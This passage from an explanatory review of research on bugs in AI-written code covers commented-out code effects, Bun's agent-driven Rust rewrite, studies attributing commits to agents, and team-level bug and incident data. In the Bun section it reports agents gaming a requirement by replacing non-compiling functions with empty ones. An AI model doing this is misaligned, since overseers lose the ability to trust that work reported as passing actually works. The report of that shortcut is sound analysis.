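| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 533 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 | 751 | 714 |

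Faulty commented-out code increased the number of faults by 21% to 25% on average. The largest increase was 58%, for Copilot with Claude when the comment was three lines below the gap to be filled. Harmless commented-out code of the same length led to fewer faults, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the increase.

For Copilot, these averages exaggerate the usual effect. Commented-out code below the gap raised its faults by 44% to 58%, but commented-out code above the gap raised them by only about 8% with Claude and 12% with GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues found that in real projects, 63% of commented-out code was within eight lines above similar live code and only 7% was within three lines below it.

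With the second half of each comment deleted, faults still rose by 10% to 32% on average, so the models often completed the faulty pattern themselves instead of only copying it. Tagging the comment `<Vulnerable>` didn't prevent the increase.

The last column of the table shows the effect of adding "Do not refer to the commented-out code" to the request. This reduced faults by at most 22%, which Huang and colleagues consider a weak remedy. But that percentage is of all faults, including many that would have appeared without the commented-out code. For Copilot with GPT-4o, the commented-out code added 173 faults and the instruction removed more than half that number, 96. For Cursor with GPT-4o, the instruction removed more faults than the commented-out code had added. With Claude, it removed only about a quarter of the added faults in both tools.

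The researchers chose places where a person had already made a mistake, so the high starting numbers don't mean that 40% to 60% of generated code is faulty. The faults in the study also include 360 maintainability or structural problems, which are closer to code smells than to bugs. Both models are from 2024, and the tools were given only one file. Still, deleting old commented-out code takes little effort, and version history keeps a copy.

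### Rewriting a whole program

Two projects in 2026 were far larger than any of these benchmark tasks. One involved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. He works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun.

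In the other project, GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, as Engineer's Codex reports in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work.

Translation avoids much of the difficulty of finding the right context. The agent had to turn each of Bun's 1,448 Zig files into a Rust file that did the same thing, so it always had the old code as a model. Before starting, Sumner and Claude also wrote a guide to translating common patterns and a table showing how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Translation also tends to preserve unwritten rules. An agent translating a correct version of `salesByDay` would carry over the call to `TradingDay.of` without having to know why it was there, while an agent writing the function for the first time would have to discover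 the rule.

Bun's existing tests also made the result much easier to check than a new feature, because the correct behavior was already known from the old program. The tests are written in TypeScript and test Bun from the outside, so they worked on the Rust version unchanged. On Linux, about 60,000 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new version only when all the tests passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

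Ordinary changes rarely have tests this complete, because nobody has written tests for the new behaviour. In FFmpeg, GPT-4o's changes passed the existing tests all 56 times that Chong and colleagues ran them, but only 10 of its 75 changes were correct, so at least 46 of the passes were for wrong changes, some of which changed nothing.

The agents working on Bun also had far more room for trial and error. The rewrite cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 16 cents for each line added, while GPT-5.2's best run on SWE-Bench ProMax cost about 1.4 cents for each line in the developers' own changes. The agents still took bad shortcuts. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, they began replacing functions that didn't compile with empty ones. He changed the instructions so that other copies of Claude reviewing the code would reject such workarounds.

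By July, Sumner knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a check that something is true. The agents translated this as `debug_assert!`, which Rust leaves out of release builds along with its contents. The function never ran in the released program, which broke automatic page updates for some developers, while debug builds worked normally. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. A smaller mistake made Bun show the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`.

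Besides these 19 bugs, Sumner lists 128 in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, including memory leaks and crashes. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because people had years to find the old bugs and about two months to find the new ones. The team also worked on the code after translating it, so the rewrite alone doesn't account for all 128 fixes. But the new version was heavily used, although Bun hadn't yet made it a regular release. It had been running inside Claude Code since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated in July that it was on millions of devices.

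Other ports have relied on existing tests in the same way. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote Git in Rust and that the result passes Git's entire test suite. But a port copies a program at one point in time, and the original keeps changing. In a November 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads the download tool curl, pointed out that several Rust rewrites of curl lacked more than 200 bug fixes that his project had made in a little over three weeks. Unless the maintainers of those rewrites keep copying such fixes, their users will run into bugs that the original no longer has.

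## Do AI-written changes introduce more bugs than human-written ones?

The bugs in Bun's rewrite were easy to attribute because agents wrote nearly all the new code. Most projects mix AI-written and human-written changes, and their histories often don't show which is which. Two studies that trace bug fixes back to earlier changes find that AI-written changes introduce fewer bugs than human-written ones. Studies that count warnings, review findings or follow-up changes give mixed results. Most of the known biases make merged AI-written changes look better than they are, so the evidence is also consistent with AI-written changes having a somewhat higher bug rate.

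### How researchers find AI-written changes

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace left by AI coding agents. Some agents commit under their own account, and others add a line to the commit message, such as `Co-authored-by: Claude`. Aider, an open-source tool, adds "(aider)" to the programmer's name. Other tools leave only a configuration file, which shows that somebody set up the tool but not which changes it wrote.

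A search for one kind of trace can miss nearly all AI-written commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to autumn 2025, and only 28,154 of them (3.3%) came from its own account. The true total is unknown because these searches can't find commits that leave no trace. They also return false matches. In hand-checked samples of commits identified by their messages, the identification was correct for 75% in the 2025 data and about 90% in the 2026 data.

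Studies based on AIDev, a widely used public dataset of agents' pull requests, are largely about Codex, while studies based on commits are largely about other tools. AIDev has 814,522 pull requests from Codex and 5,137 from Claude Code. The commit data has only 843 commits from Codex. Projects often combine the commits in a Codex pull request into one when they merge it, which removes the agent's name.

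Programmers can also remove the traces. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution line with any text, and Cursor lets them turn its line off, as Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out. They tested whether software could recognise agents' commits without these lines. In a set of 2.7 million commits, 5.9% of them by known agents, the best detector found half of the agents' commits, but only a third of the commits it flagged were by a known agent. (Some of the others may have been AI-written commits without a trace, so the detector could be better than it looks.)

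The main clue to whether AI or a person wrote a commit was the length of its message, typically 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for people. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits with similar message lengths and amounts of changed code, their main detector did little better than guessing at identifying Claude Code's commits.

In most of these studies, "human-written" only means that the researchers found no sign of AI. Horikawa and colleagues cite a check of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests in AIDev, which found that 5.0% named an agent. They also describe a pull request to a media player that had no AI signature, so a dataset that relies on signatures would count it as human. It added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, while the contributor said that AI had only completed lines.

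### Tracing bug fixes back to their source

Khosravani and Mockus used a simplified form of SZZ. For each commit in which a person fixed a bug, they checked whether an agent had written the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes that followed an agent's commit by the agent's share of all commits in the project. If Claude Code wrote 20% of the commits, chance alone would put one of its commits before 20% of the fixes. The ratio for Claude Code was 0.33, so in this example its commits would come before 6.6% of the fixes. The ratios for the open-source agents OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56.

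These ratios don't mean that Claude Code introduces a third as many bugs as people do. The method counts only fixes by people, so it misses bugs that Claude Code both introduces and fixes. The ratio also depends on who works on which files. Suppose an agent and a person each write half of a project's commits but never edit the same file. Every fix by the person then follows one of the person's own commits, and the agent's ratio is zero however many bugs it introduces.

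Khosravani and Mockus call this their weakest evidence for another reason, which is that between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from their data. They compared their shortcut with standard SZZ on 357 cases, and the two agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had written the earlier change. But agents had written only 1% to 2% of those changes, so labeling every change as human-written would have matched standard SZZ about as often.

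Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* They took 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, from the same popular Python projects and periods, and used a standard SZZ tool to find which ones introduced bugs. They divided the time each project had used agents into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's introduced bugs.

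| Agents compared with people | First part | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.560 | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.021 |
| Effect size (Cramér's V) | 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.041 | 0.068 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if agents and people were equally likely to introduce bugs. Only the last p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe the differences as mostly not significant. But all four differences are in the same direction, and combining them with Stouffer's method, a standard way to pool separate tests, gives a p-value of about 0.005. The difference in this sample is therefore probably not due to chance, though it may come from the kind of work that agents get.

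Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also call the effects negligible, which is the conventional label for such low values of Cramér's V. For two groups of equal size, V can be converted into a difference between the two shares:

difference = 2 × V × √( *p*(1 − *p*) )

Here *p* is the share of all pull requests that introduced a bug. If *p* were 20%, the difference in the fourth part would be 2 × 0.068 × 0.4, or about 5.4 percentage points, for example 17.3% for agents and 22.7% for people. Most teams would care about a difference of that size. In the first part, the difference would be about 1 point.

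The SZZ tool is unreliable. In an earlier test on known bugs, which Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, it found 67% of the commits that introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had actually introduced one. If it wrongly flags commits by agents and people at the same rate, the difference between the two groups will look smaller than it is.

### Revert rates differ between agents

Whether projects revert AI-written commits more often than human-written ones varies by tool. In Khosravani and Mockus's data, projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of people's commits in the same projects. Projects also reverted Aider's commits less often than people's (0.17% compared with 0.90%), but they reverted OpenHands's more often (1.38% compared with 1.03%).

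Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests from AIDev for 90 days each.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Devin | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 17,756 | 267 | 946 | 2,094 | 2,185 | 3,035 |
| Reverted within 90 days (%) | 6.1 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 14.5 | 11.5 |

Of the five agents, only Codex has a significantly lower revert rate than people, and only Devin has a significantly higher one. The agents' combined rate is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, because three-quarters of the pull requests are from Codex. Without Codex, the rate is 13.0%, slightly above the human rate. A single figure for "AI code" therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

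Kraishan's rates are much higher than Khosravani and Mockus's, probably because he counted commits that mention a revert and touch the file that the pull request had changed most. Such a commit may undo somebody else's change to that file, so pull requests that change busy files will seem to be reverted more often. The comparison with people is also less reliable than it looks, because only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests, far fewer than the number from Codex alone, come from projects that also supplied human ones. If the other projects are quieter, their files will get fewer reverts whoever writes the code.

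### Warnings in 302,600 AI-written commits

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of faults in AI-written changes, *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected about 302,600 commits with traces of five AI tools from 6,299 projects in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit and counted the new issues on lines the commit had changed. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

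Code smells, such as unused variables, made up 89.3% of these issues, security issues 4.7%, and correctness issues 6.0%. Most of the correctness issues were uses of undefined variables. About 0.5% of all commits (1,650) introduced a correctness issue. In one, the agent Devin changed the web-scraping tool Firecrawl so that it passed on a value called `cache`, which didn't exist at that point in the code. The function would crash whenever that line ran, and the maintainers took 42 days to fix the bug.

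Static analysis misses many bugs, so the 0.5% isn't an estimate of the bug rate. It also raises false alarms, which made up about 14% of the issues in a sample that Liu and colleagues checked by hand.

The study by Liu and colleagues has no human baseline, so its figures can't be used to tell whether AI-written changes have more issues than human-written ones. They explain that programmers can use AI without leaving a trace, which kept them from putting together a reliable set of purely human commits.

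The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that AI tools struggle with changes that need a deeper understanding of the program. But new code tends to introduce faults whoever writes it, so human commits might show the same pattern.

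About 22.7% of the issues were still in the latest version of the code. The share was similar for issues less than three months old (21.3%) and those more than nine months old (22.8%), which suggests that most issues that disappear do so early and the rest tend to stay. Not all of the issues that disappeared were deliberately fixed, because some were in files that somebody later deleted or rewrote.

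### Later changes to AI-written code

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies AI-written code by programmers' comments, such as "generated by ChatGPT". It matches this code with human-written code of similar length, in the same language and project, from before the project's first known use of AI. Using earlier code largely keeps undisclosed AI-written code out of the human group.

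The AI-written code had fewer warnings from the scanner CodeQL than the human-written code, 10.04 per thousand lines compared with 13.56. The overall rates of the most serious warnings were almost the same (0.51 and 0.52), but the AI-written code had a higher rate in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby and a lower rate in C++, Java and Python. This pattern is hard to attribute to the languages themselves, because C and C++ share many of the same dangers but had opposite results.

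AI-written code also had less duplication. About 13% of it duplicated code in other files, compared with 27% of human-written code. This is usually an advantage because duplicated code is a code smell, although Mao and colleagues describe it as less reuse. The lower figure doesn't show that AI tools make better use of existing functions, because a search for copied text can miss a new function that does the same job as an old one in different words. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also cite a study that found more redundant code in agents' changes.

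Commits with AI-written code needed about as many follow-up changes as human-written commits in the first 7 days, but more within 30 and 90 days. They were slightly more likely to need a fix, even though they were smaller. A small number of commits that were changed repeatedly accounted for much of the difference.

The choice of human code could have produced some of this difference. Mao and colleagues took the human code from periods when the project's size was stable, but didn't restrict the AI-written code this way. Recent code changes more often in a fast-growing project, whoever wrote it. Programming habits have also changed. Horikawa and colleagues found that commits with no sign of AI now change more lines per file than commits did before AI tools existed, and they advise against using those older commits for comparison.

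### CodeRabbit's 1.7-fold figure

CodeRabbit's widely quoted *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* compares 320 open-source pull requests with signs of AI and 150 without. According to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*, the AI group had 10.83 issues per pull request, about 1.7 times the human group's 6.45. CodeRabbit sells code-review software, so it benefits if AI-written code seems to need more review. Its summary of the results in *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?*, a Stack Overflow article that CodeRabbit sponsored, ends with a free-trial offer.

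The article's claim that AI "created 1.7 times as many bugs as humans" is based on a count of issues that includes formatting and naming problems. Even the narrower category of logic and correctness issues includes some that aren't real bugs. CodeRabbit counted 194 of these per 100 AI pull requests, 75% more than the human rate, which is therefore about 111 per 100. If these were all bugs, the average human pull request would contain more than one.

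Counting issues per pull request also makes longer ones look worse. In Kraishan's data, a simple pattern search found a possible security problem in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of people's. But the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52, and the difference in possible problems per line was negligible. If the AI pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were 1.7 times as long as the human ones, length alone could explain the result.

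The report's author also acknowledged that it was hard to verify who had written the code, according to ITPro. CodeRabbit looked for signs of AI use, such as commit messages and configuration files, but a configuration file doesn't show that AI wrote a particular change.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the researchers counted different things. CodeRabbit found more issues in AI-written changes, while Mao and colleagues found fewer warnings. Counting warnings or review findings as bugs overstates the bug rates of both AI-written and human-written code, so its effect on the comparison is less predictable.

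Agents and people get different tasks. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, agents most often worked on documentation, dependency updates and testing, and documentation changes are unlikely to introduce bugs. Easier tasks make agents look better and can even reverse a comparison. Suppose agents introduce bugs in 24% of new features and 3% of documentation changes, while people introduce them in 20% and 2%. If features make up 30% of agents' work and 70% of people's, and documentation makes up the rest, the overall rates are 9.3% for agents and 14.6% for people, although agents are worse at both tasks.

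Agents don't always get easier work, though. Khosravani and Mockus report that across all of AIDev, 43% of agents' pull requests add features, compared with 29% of people's. If features cause more bugs than other changes, this would make agents look worse. In the commit data, by contrast, Claude Code does more bug fixing than people. Neither of the two SZZ studies matched changes by task.

SZZ undercounts bugs in recent changes, and the size of the undercount depends on how long bugs take to fix. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 212 pairs of real pull requests in which the second fixed a bug from the first. The median gap between the two was 88 days, the mean 158 and the longest 1,215.

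These figures can be turned into a rough estimate of how many bugs a study will see. A lognormal curve, which suits delays that are mostly short but occasionally very long, has the same median and mean if the share of bugs fixed after *t* days is

F(*t*) = Φ( ln(*t*/88) / 1.08 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.08 is √( 2 ln(158/88) ).

| Days since the change | 7 | 30 | 90 | 180 | 365 | 730 |
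|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed so far (%) | 1 | 16 | 51 | 75 | 91 | 97 |

Suppose a study compares 1,000 agent-written changes from 90 days ago with 1,000 human-written changes from two years ago, and each group introduced 100 bugs. SZZ could find at most 51 of the agents' bugs and 97 of the people's, so the agents would seem to have introduced about half as many. The two groups would look equal only if the agents had introduced 1.9 times as many bugs as the people.

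The real curve may differ, because Patel and colleagues used only bugs that a later pull request fixed and a test could reproduce. They also left out anything before 2021, which excludes the slowest fixes.

Khosravani and Mockus's ratios are the most exposed to this bias. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues largely avoided it by comparing pull requests from the same periods, and Kraishan largely avoided it by following each pull request for 90 days. Even these comparisons are fair only if agents' bugs are found as quickly as people's. If agents' bugs are harder to spot, as seems likely once compilers and tests have removed the obvious ones, the comparisons will still undercount agents' bugs relative to people's.

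Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that the agents' share of bug-introducing pull requests fell between the second and third parts of the period. They suggest that reviewers or the tools had improved, but the fall may also have happened because people had had less time to find bugs in the later pull requests.

**Edits and rejections before merging.** People often correct AI-written code before merging it. In a study of Claude Code that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of the merged pull requests went through further changes first, some of them bug fixes. Maintainers also reject agents' pull requests more often than people's. In the Python projects that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied, maintainers merged about 77% of agents' pull requests and 85% of people's. They merged only 38% of those from one agent, Devin.

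When reviewers edit or reject AI-written changes, the tools look more reliable than they are on their own. The bug rate after editing is the right measure for a team that wants to know how many bugs reach its product, but it doesn't account for the reviewers' work. A team that uses the same tools without that editing should expect a higher rate.

**Undetected AI use.** When a study counts AI-written changes as human-written, the two groups' bug rates look more alike than they are. If 40% of the changes labelled human-written are really AI-written, and these have the same bug rate as the changes known to be AI-written, a true difference of 5 percentage points shrinks to 3. This mislabelling can hide a difference in either direction but can't reverse it.

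The problem is probably growing. Developers in the JetBrains survey used AI for most of their code, so the code that a new study labels "human" could be written largely with AI help. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that AI tools record their involvement when they make a commit, because later analysis can't reliably detect it.

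## Do teams that adopt these tools end up with more bugs?

Teams that adopt AI tools probably end up with more bugs in total, mainly because they make more changes. It is much less clear whether each change becomes more likely to contain a bug. Most of the controlled studies count warnings or reverts instead of bugs, and many of the figures on bugs and outages come from companies that sell tools for dealing with them.

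One of the main problems with comparing single changes is telling which ones AI wrote. Studying whole teams avoids this, because researchers only need to know when a team started using AI. A team's bug count also includes indirect effects, such as bugs that get past reviewers who have too much to read. The hard part is estimating how many bugs the team would have had without the tools.

### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

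The usual method is **difference-in-differences**. It takes the change among teams that adopted a tool and subtracts the change among similar teams that didn't. Here is an invented example:

| Bugs reported per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that adopted the tool | 20 | 30 | +10 |
| Similar teams that didn't | 18 | 22 | +4 |

estimated effect = (30 − 20) − (22 − 18) = 6 bugs a month

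The other teams also had 4 more bugs than before, perhaps because the software had gained users, who reported more problems, so attributing all 10 of the adopters' extra bugs to the tool would overstate its effect. The adopters also started with 2 more bugs than the other teams, so comparing only the "after" figures would give too large an effect, 8.

The estimate is right only if the adopters would also have had 4 more bugs without the tool, which is called the parallel trends assumption. It fails if, for example, teams adopt AI because they are about to build a large new product, which would bring more bugs anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups' bug counts moved together in the months before adoption, but they can't use this to rule out another change that began at the same time as the tool.

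Teams usually adopt a tool at different times, which gives researchers more comparisons. If one team adopts in June and another in October, researchers can treat the second as a non-adopter until October and compare it with the first.

### Defects at a Chinese carmaker

In *The Promise and Peril of AI-Assisted Programming*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to the development logs of a large Chinese car manufacturer that had adopted an assistant similar to GitHub Copilot. This is one of the few controlled studies to count actual defects. Defect density didn't fall significantly after adoption, but the defects were more severe.

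Using completion was associated with lower defect density and using chat with higher density, but both were associated with more severe defects.

The rise in severity with completion may not mean that teams had more severe defects. Suppose a team has 100 defects, 20 of them severe, and completion prevents 40 of the minor ones. The team still has 20 severe defects, but they now make up 33% of the total instead of 20%. This doesn't explain the result for chat, where defect density and severity both went up.

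The results for completion and chat are associations. Programmers might turn to chat for the hardest parts of their work, where the code would have more defects whoever wrote it. They might also check a long block of code from a chat less carefully than a single completed line.

A team that writes more code can end up with more defects in total even if its defect density is unchanged. The assistant in this study was a code suggestion tool, so the results may not apply to coding agents.

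### Warnings in open-source projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They dated each project's adoption by its first Cursor configuration file. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had no such file but had the same main language and similar recent activity. The table shows the average effects, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

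| | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |

The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow, and it rises with features such as conditions nested inside other conditions. Projects added three to five times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. The extra warnings and complexity remained, and further analysis suggested that they slowed later work.

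*The Hidden Cost of Vibe Coding*, a summary by TestCollab, which sells test management software, reports that warnings about naming, unused code, complexity and style increased the most, though warnings about logic errors and security also rose. A 30% increase in warnings therefore doesn't mean 30% more bugs. The summary also reports that complexity was only about 9% higher after the researchers accounted for each project's size and recent development, so much of the 42% increase may have come from projects growing faster.

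Adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends before adoption, which makes it more plausible that Cursor caused the increases. But the comparison projects could have been using Copilot or ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to whatever tools developers already used. The median adopter also had only three contributors and 209 commits, so the results may not apply to a large codebase with established review and testing.

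Coding agents seem to have a similar effect. Agarwal and colleagues found that warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by 39% after open-source projects adopted agents. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed that data to see whether instruction files made a difference. These files, kept in the repository, tell an agent about the project's conventions, such as how to name things or where to put tests.

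The clearest comparison was among projects that had not used AI code editors before adopting agents. Complexity rose by 53% in projects without instruction files or other shared AI settings and by 27% in projects with them. Warnings rose 1.7 times as much in the projects without such settings. Both groups made 28% to 38% more commits.

Instruction files might help by giving the agent information it lacks, as they seem to have done for Microsoft's .NET developers. But other things could explain the difference. A team that writes down its conventions may also review code more carefully, and some of the projects may have used better models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the files' effect as a hypothesis to test. A fair test would give agents the same tasks in the same projects, with and without the files.

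A study with a simpler design, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), found no broad decline in quality. Fang, Zhang and colleagues collected saved AI chats from 1,240 open-source projects and compared projects before and after the first chat, using measures that included issues labelled as bugs. Their main sample had 608 projects that were already on GitHub when the first chat took place.

This result is weak evidence that AI doesn't add bugs. The study had no comparison group, so a general improvement over the same period could have hidden a harmful effect. The 1,240 projects also had only 12,747 issues, or about 10 each, and not every issue is a bug. With so few, even a large increase in bugs could be hard to detect. The projects averaged about two contributors, so many bugs probably never became issues, because the person who noticed the problem could fix it themselves.

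### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as the Cursor study, examines a much larger codebase. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at an unnamed software company whose code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, developers were mostly using Claude Code, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

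The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same month, and they attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI.

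Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

**Review load.** The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer had about twice as many to handle (3.1 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 2). The table applies the study's percentages to a company that starts with 100 pull requests.

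| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster, and the number that no person reviewed increased ninefold. Most of these probably had an automated review, since the share of all pull requests with one rose from 19% to 84%. Whether more bugs got through depends on how well automated reviewers find them compared with the people they replaced.

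The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but the researchers estimate that reverts per developer had still risen 1.4-fold by April 2026, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests.

The study also found that, after the company set its goal, AI-authored pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts. This means only that developers seldom used AI to undo a change. The figure doesn't measure how often they had to undo changes that AI had written.

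Pull requests that fixed bugs rose 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall. This could mean that the new code had more bugs or that developers now had time to fix old ones. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data from the company's bug tracker.

They did check whether developers tended to fix a bug soon after merging an AI-authored pull request. Within 7 or 14 days, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But two weeks is too short to reveal most bugs. Going by the delays in Patel and colleagues' pairs of bugs and fixes, developers fix only about 4% of bugs within 14 days.

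He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, and note that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Their conclusion seems right, but quality could still have declined more slowly or less visibly.

Comparing developers within one company can also hide some of the harm. If overloaded reviewers miss more bugs, they will miss them in everyone's code, including that of developers who don't use AI. Quality then falls in both groups, and a difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the shared decline. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare whole companies that adopted AI at different times.

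### Incidents and rollbacks

An incident is a failure, such as an outage, that is serious enough to need a response. Few companies publish their incident counts, but Honeycomb does. It sells tools for monitoring software and has a codebase of about 2.1 million lines. In August 2025, its founders asked everyone at the company to aim to double their productivity within a year. By June 2026, AI had helped write at least 82.6% of new lines, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. The last row of the table combines the company's figures for incidents and pull requests.

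| | 2024, average quarter | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 18.5 | 32 | 53 |
| Incidents, relative to 2024 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Pull requests, relative to baseline | 1 | about 2.5 | about 2.5 |
| Incidents per pull request, relative to 2024 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.15 |

Changes seemed to have become safer after the first quarter, but the second quarter reversed this. If the rate per pull request had stayed the same as in 2024, Honeycomb would have had about 92 incidents over the two quarters (18.5 × 2.5 × 2). It had 85, a difference well within the range of chance. The company had nearly two and a half times as many incidents as before, but the risk of each change seems to have stayed about the same.

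Honeycomb had no comparison group and was hiring, reorganising and starting new projects at the same time, so the figures don't show that AI caused the extra incidents. The company reports no spectacular failure caused by AI, and credits safeguards that limit the damage, such as switches that turn a new feature off without a new release. Incident counts don't reflect this benefit, because a brief slowdown counts the same as a long outage.

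The result can also depend on whether a team counts failures per change or per release. In *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026), an engineer describes a team that adopted Claude Code and began putting about 10 pull requests into each release instead of 2. The share of releases that the team had to roll back rose from about 8% to 17%. If each pull request has the same independent chance *p* of causing a rollback, the chance that a release with *n* pull requests fails is

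1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If releases of 2 pull requests fail 8% of the time, *p* ≈ 4.1%, and if releases of 10 fail 17% of the time, *p* ≈ 1.8%. Each change therefore became less than half as likely to cause a failure, even though releases failed twice as often. The engineer blames the higher failure rate on larger releases, and the calculation supports this. Smaller releases would also make it easier to find the change at fault. But this is only one team, and the changes may have become smaller or simpler over the same period.

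Larger companies have mostly described how they prepared for more code changes. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify responded to the increase by reviewing its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases. Companies that sell coding tools tend to measure speed before quality. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that teams using its agent merged 19% more pull requests, and that the company plans to measure quality next.

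### Telemetry from 22,000 developers

The most alarming large-scale figures come from Faros, which sells software that collects data from companies' development tools. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers about two years of data, up to March 2026, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest use.

| | Change from low to high AI use |
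|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The bug figures are fairly consistent with each other. With 16.2% more pull requests and 28.7% more bugs in each, bugs per developer should rise by about 50% (1.162 × 1.287 ≈ 1.50), close to the reported 54%.

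The figures for incidents are inconsistent. Faros reports that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and pull requests by 16.2%. If all the figures described the same teams, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 ≈ 1.36), but Faros reports that they more than tripled. The figures probably come from different sets of companies, since Faros reported any measure for which it had data from at least six. The reported tripling is therefore a poor guide to what a typical team should expect.

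The pull requests were also about 50% longer, which suggests that bugs per line fell by about 15% (1.287 ÷ 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Faros says it hasn't yet tested whether longer pull requests explain most of the decline in quality.

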